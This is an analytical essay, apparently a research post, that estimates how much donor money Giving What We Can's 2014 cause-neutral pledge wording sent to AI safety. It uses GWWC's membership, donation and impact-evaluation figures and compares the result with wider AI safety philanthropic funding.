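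She should also ask whether the lobbying group is better by enough to make up for the lost deduction. Adams's rule of thumb is to choose the non-deductible option if it seems at least twice as good. That is enough for a donor who pays tax at 40%, because a deductible gift of $100 costs her only $60, which means she can give the deductible charity about 1.67 times as much for the same cost.

Now suppose she could earn $100,000 at a software company but takes a job at an AI safety organisation for $60,000. She gives up $40,000 a year for the cause and still owes $6,000. Giving What We Can's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* says that the pledged amount stays the same, even for people who left better-paid work. Adams gave up about 30% of her salary to join GWWC and still gives a tenth of what remains.

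Luke Moore of GWWC, giving guidance and not a formal ruling, described one way for a member to count forgone pay. She can count salary she gives back to her employer if she believes the money does at least as much good there as at any other nonprofit, and if she can start receiving it again whenever she likes. If her contract sets her salary at $60,000 and she tells the organisation to pay her $54,000, the $6,000 can fulfil her pledge. She can't count extra salary that she merely suspects she could have negotiated.

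One member objected that the spirit of the pledge is to give up part of one's *possible* income, which would make the pay cut count. Moore answered that GWWC would then have to judge hypothetical careers, and the objector conceded that this would be messy. The pledge's wording also supports Moore, since it commits members to giving a tenth of "what I earn". Still, the rule can produce odd results, since her pay cut may do far more for AI safety than her donation could, yet only the donation counts. GWWC does allow some flexibility. She can give less in a year when money is tight and make it up later, or resign if the pledge is keeping her from more valuable work.

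### Did the public know what it was joining?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed the movement's online discussions for four years. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she argues that effective altruists talked to newcomers about global poverty while the movement's core members cared most about AI and existential risk. She argues that vague phrases such as "doing good" and "helping others" let both projects share a name. As evidence that this was not a recent change, she quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and are then often convinced by the case for reducing existential risk.

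Her argument is about the whole movement, but "the lives of others" in the cause-neutral pledge is the sort of phrase she means. Her description fits GWWC best in 2015 and early 2016, when the pledge was open to every cause but the website was mostly about poverty.

The best reply is that none of this was secret. Gleiberman works from published texts and quotes leaders of the movement complaining that people wrongly think it is only about poverty. GWWC debated the new wording on a public forum, where Hutchinson said plainly that some members gave to the Future of Humanity Institute. This answers the charge of concealment, but a newcomer who read only the website would still have had little reason to think that AI was involved. In 2026, existential risk appears in the site's main menu.

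Alyssa Vance (2016), in *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge*, made almost the opposite complaint, that members hadn't changed enough. She thought many still meant to give to GiveWell's charities even though the pledge no longer favoured poverty. She compared them to a man who packs for a camping trip in Nevada, switches to Alaska the day before, and takes the same clothes. She argued that GiveWell had originally served busy, cautious people giving away spare cash, while pledgers were making a serious commitment for decades and should do more of their own research.

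One commenter replied that the best place to give $1,500 is very likely also the best place to give $7,500, and that people with little time are right to rely on someone they trust. This seems correct, and Vance had only an impression of where members meant to give. But GWWC had just adopted GiveWell's list as its own in late 2016, so members who relied on it then would have given to the same poverty charities under any of the three wordings.

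## How much pledge money the change sent to AI safety

Most of the first people to sign the cause-neutral pledge still planned to give to poverty charities. GWWC's membership jumped in December 2014 and January 2015, right after the change, but this was because of a campaign by Ravi Patel, a medical student at Cambridge, and some friends, rather than because donors with other causes had been waiting for the new pledge. Patel and his friends had the idea of getting people to take the pledge as a New Year's resolution, and they ran the campaign through a Facebook event. GWWC's director of community later said that the campaign and the new wording happened to coincide, and that GWWC hadn't heard from Patel beforehand.

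Of the people who clicked "attend" or "maybe" on the event page, 83 became members in those two months. Seven of them said when they joined that they planned to give to causes other than poverty. About seven more people with such plans joined by other routes in the same period. The director, who had spoken to quite a few of the event's recruits, guessed that most of them didn't know the pledge had changed.

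Fourteen people is a noticeable number for a society of about 650, but it doesn't amount to much money. In Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014*, the members who had joined in 2013 and recorded any donations gave a median of $2,278 and a mean of $11,651. Fourteen people would give about $32,000 a year at the median, or about $163,000 at the mean. That total also includes donations to every other cause except poverty, including animal welfare, where the change mattered most. Some of the fourteen were probably giving already, as critics of the change had predicted.

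Membership kept growing quickly. Vasco Grilo, the donor who wanted GWWC to say which cause is best, used GWWC's database to count 116 new pledges in 2013, 398 in 2014, 683 in 2015 and 974 in 2016 (*My impact assessment of Giving What We Can*, 2023). This growth started before the pledge's wording changed, so the new wording can't explain all of it. GWWC had 386 members who joined before 2014 and 644 members by late October 2014, so about 258 people joined in the ten months before the change, more than twice as many as in the whole of 2013.

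### Where members' money went in 2014

The 386 members who joined before 2014 recorded donations of $2,438,289 for that year. They gave 42% of this money to the sixteen organisations that GWWC counted as top charities, such as the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveDirectly, compared with 50% in 2013.

The other 58%, about $1.4 million, was not existential-risk money. It included gifts to animal charities, local causes, GWWC's own parent charity and any poverty charity missing from GWWC's list. Most of it probably went to global health and development, since the vast majority of members' donations that year did. Gifts to MIRI seem to have been tiny.

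The fall from 50% to 42% can't be an effect of the change either. GWWC adopted the new text in the last four weeks of 2014, the new text did not alter existing members' promises, and the review left out everyone who joined that year. The two figures also cover different people. The 2013 figure covers members who joined before 2013, and the 2014 figure adds those who joined during 2013. These newer members gave $838,887, about a third of the total. If the older members still gave half their donations to top charities, the newer members would account for the whole fall by giving 28% of theirs. The newer members' mean donation was five times their median, so a few large donors could easily have brought their share down to that level.

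### Giving by cause since 2020

GWWC is now far bigger. Its *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, reports that roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million a year in donations with it. That includes people who donate through GWWC's website but have never signed a pledge.

*GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* gives rough shares of recorded donations by cause: nearly 60% went to improving human wellbeing, slightly under 10% to animal welfare, and slightly over 10% to "creating a better future". About 20% went to several causes at once or to causes GWWC couldn't identify. Grilo left out that last group and put the share for "creating a better future" at 13.3%. That figure is too high for AI safety alone, because the category also covers risks unrelated to AI.

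The next evaluation used different categories, which makes it hard to follow the trend. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) has a category for reducing global catastrophic risk and lists climate change and movement building separately. Aidan Whitfield, a researcher at GWWC, categorised the 100 organisations that received the most pledge money, which accounted for 78% of it, and a random sample of 30 others. He left out some of GWWC's largest donors and warned that this probably affected the results. Among people who hadn't pledged, for example, including a single $10 million gift to a climate fund would have changed the results dramatically.

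*GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) links to a new sheet that sorts pledge donations by cause. But the summaries of the last two evaluations don't give a percentage for catastrophic risks, and GWWC's cause areas don't separate AI from the other risks. The best available starting point for AI safety is therefore the catastrophic risk share from 2020–2022, with a wide margin on both sides. AI safety might receive only half of that share, or about 5% of all pledge donations. If interest in AI has doubled the share and nearly all of it now goes to AI safety, the figure would be around 20%.

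### From pledge money to the effect of the wording

We can estimate how much money the change sent to AI safety each year by multiplying four numbers: the amount pledgers give in a year, the share of it that goes to AI safety, the share of that AI safety money they would not have given without GWWC, and the share of this additional money that depended on the 2014 wording.

| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
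| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge donations per year | $32 million | $80 million | GWWC's records |
| Share going to AI safety | 5% | 20% | assumption, based on 2020–2022 |
| Part caused by GWWC | 13.7% | 37.3% | GWWC's surveys |
| Part that depended on the wording | 5% | 50% | assumption |
| Extra money for AI safety per year | about $11,000 | about $3 million | |

The low figure for pledge donations comes from the 2023–2024 evaluation. The top 100 recipients received $49.3 million, which implies a total of about $63 million over two years. The high figure is the total of all donations GWWC recorded in a year, which certainly includes some money given outside the pledge.

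The third row is based on a survey in which GWWC asked pledgers how much they would have given if they had never come across it. Whitfield assumed that GWWC had influenced people who didn't reply half as much as those who did. He estimated that GWWC caused 37.3% of giving by ordinary pledgers and 13.7% by the largest donors, or 32.7% overall. These estimates rely on pledgers' guesses and cover everything GWWC does, including its website and recommendations, so the pledge alone probably caused less.

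GWWC's estimate for 2014 was higher, at 51%. GWWC compared the percentage each member had pledged with the percentage they said they would have given anyway, so someone who pledged 10% and would otherwise have given 4% counted as 60%. It then averaged over members, which gave a student donating $500 as much weight as a professional donating $50,000. In the later surveys, bigger donors credited GWWC with a smaller share of their giving. Before adjusting for people who didn't reply, the highest-giving groups attributed around 40% of their donations to GWWC, and most others between 55% and 70%. Averaging over members therefore overstates the share of donated dollars that GWWC caused.

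The last step is the least certain because GWWC's published surveys measure its overall influence, not the influence of one phrase. The low case of 5% assumes that Hutchinson was right to expect little difference for existential-risk donors, and the true figure could be even lower. But some people found the old wording misleading and would not have signed it, and others may never have learned of GWWC's generous reading. The high case assumes that half the AI safety money GWWC causes comes from such people.

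The high case is probably much too high, even if each of its figures is possible, because the people who needed the new wording were not typical pledgers. Suppose two members each give $10,000 to AI safety. Anna had chosen AI safety years ago and refused to sign the old pledge. She would have given $9,000 without GWWC, so GWWC caused $1,000 of her giving, all of which depended on the new wording. Ben joined to fund malaria nets and changed his mind later. GWWC caused $7,000 of his giving, but none of that depended on the new wording, because the old pledge would also have let him switch to AI safety.

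GWWC caused 40% of the donors' combined $20,000, and half of the money came from someone who needed the new wording. Multiplying these averages gives $4,000, but the right answer is $1,000, because GWWC caused only that much of this person's giving. The gap reflects self-selection, since people who cared enough about AI risk to object to a phrase about developing countries had usually already decided to give.

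The pledge might still have kept Anna giving for longer. Nobody in the 2014 debate had figures for how often donors stop, but some exist now. Only about 30% of pledgers record donations with GWWC five years after their pledge begins. Members don't have to record their gifts, but when GWWC surveyed those who don't, it found little sign that most of them were still giving. So the pledge often fails to keep people giving, though without a comparison group of similar donors who never signed, nobody can say how much it helps.

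Two things could make the effect larger than this reasoning suggests. First, a donor may have joined to give to animal causes, which the old pledge didn't allow, and later switched to AI safety. GWWC might have caused most of her giving, and she would never have been a member under the old wording. Second, some donors may have moved money between causes. Respondents to the surveys behind the third row estimated how much they would have given, so the results miss a donor who gave to AI safety but would otherwise have given the same amount to malaria nets. But the change in wording would explain that shift only if the old pledge would have stopped her from switching, and it wouldn't have stopped most AI safety donors.

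### Two checks on the range

Grilo estimates that people who took a pledge between 2015 and 2022, all after the change, had given about $37 million because of GWWC by February 2023. If 13.3% of that went to creating a better future, the category received about $4.9 million over eight years. If 5% to 50% of that amount depended on the change in wording, the change accounted for between $250,000 and $2.5 million, or about $30,000 to $310,000 a year, and AI safety was only part of the category. This leaves out older members who moved to the new pledge, but it suggests that $3 million a year is far too high, at least for that period.

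GWWC's total for 2025 leads to a similar conclusion. GWWC estimates that it caused $16 million in donations to highly effective charities that year, through the pledge and its other work. At the 2020–2022 share, about $2.1 million would have gone to the whole category that includes AI. By comparison, the high case has GWWC causing nearly $6 million in donations to AI safety alone, before adjusting for the effect of the pledge's wording. Applying the same 5% to 50% adjustment to the $2.1 million gives roughly $100,000 to $1.1 million.

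GWWC cost its funders $2.3 million in 2025, so someone who valued only catastrophic-risk donations would have done about as well by giving the money directly. Someone who valued all three of GWWC's cause areas equally would have got $7 for each dollar. Whitfield commented under the 2025 results that the multiplier is lower on any particular worldview, because GWWC counts a dollar to any effective charity as equally valuable.

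The multiplier fell from 30 in 2020–2022 to 6 in 2023–2024. The reasons GWWC gives are unrelated to the pledge's wording: mostly higher costs and slower growth in pledges, and partly changes in its methods.

A few rich donors could substantially change all of these estimates. Fewer than 1% of GWWC's donors accounted for half of the donations it recorded in 2020–2022, and Grilo found that 2.75% of pledgers accounted for half of the giving that GWWC's pledges caused. Suppose one person who gives $1 million a year to AI safety signed only because the pledge was cause neutral. At the 13.7% rate for large donors, the change would have caused $137,000 a year of her giving, twelve times the entire low case. Several pledgers who give over $1 million a year now say that GWWC affects how much they give, though the evaluation's summary doesn't list the causes they support.

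### Compared with all AI safety funding

Even $3 million would be a small part of what philanthropists now spend on AI safety. A complete total is hard to find because funders publish many grants late or not at all. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought the grants database of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. A partial total is enough for this comparison, since adding the missing grants would only make the pledge's share smaller.

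The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, gave away about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview directed more than $60 million that year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The fund's AI grants and Longview's money total about $89 million, though some of Longview's money may have gone to other risks. The high case is a little over 3% of that total, which excludes Coefficient Giving, and the low case is about 0.01%.

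The gap widened in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million. The figure on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, which suggests about $350 million for the full year. The high case is about 0.6% of these three funders' combined total of at least $470 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also forecast that Coefficient Giving would donate more than twice as much as in 2025. Coefficient has committed $50 million over two years to a single organisation, Kairos, which trains and supports people entering AI safety.

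Small donations could have mattered more when the field was tiny. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that AI safety spending totaled about $9 million in 2017. On Grilo's figures, people who signed in 2015, 2016 or 2017 gave an average of about $2.5 million a year because of GWWC. If 13.3% of that went to creating a better future, and 5% to 50% of that share depended on the pledge's wording, the change brought in between $16,000 and $160,000 a year. Even if all of it had gone to AI safety, it would have been less than 2% of the field's 2017 spending.
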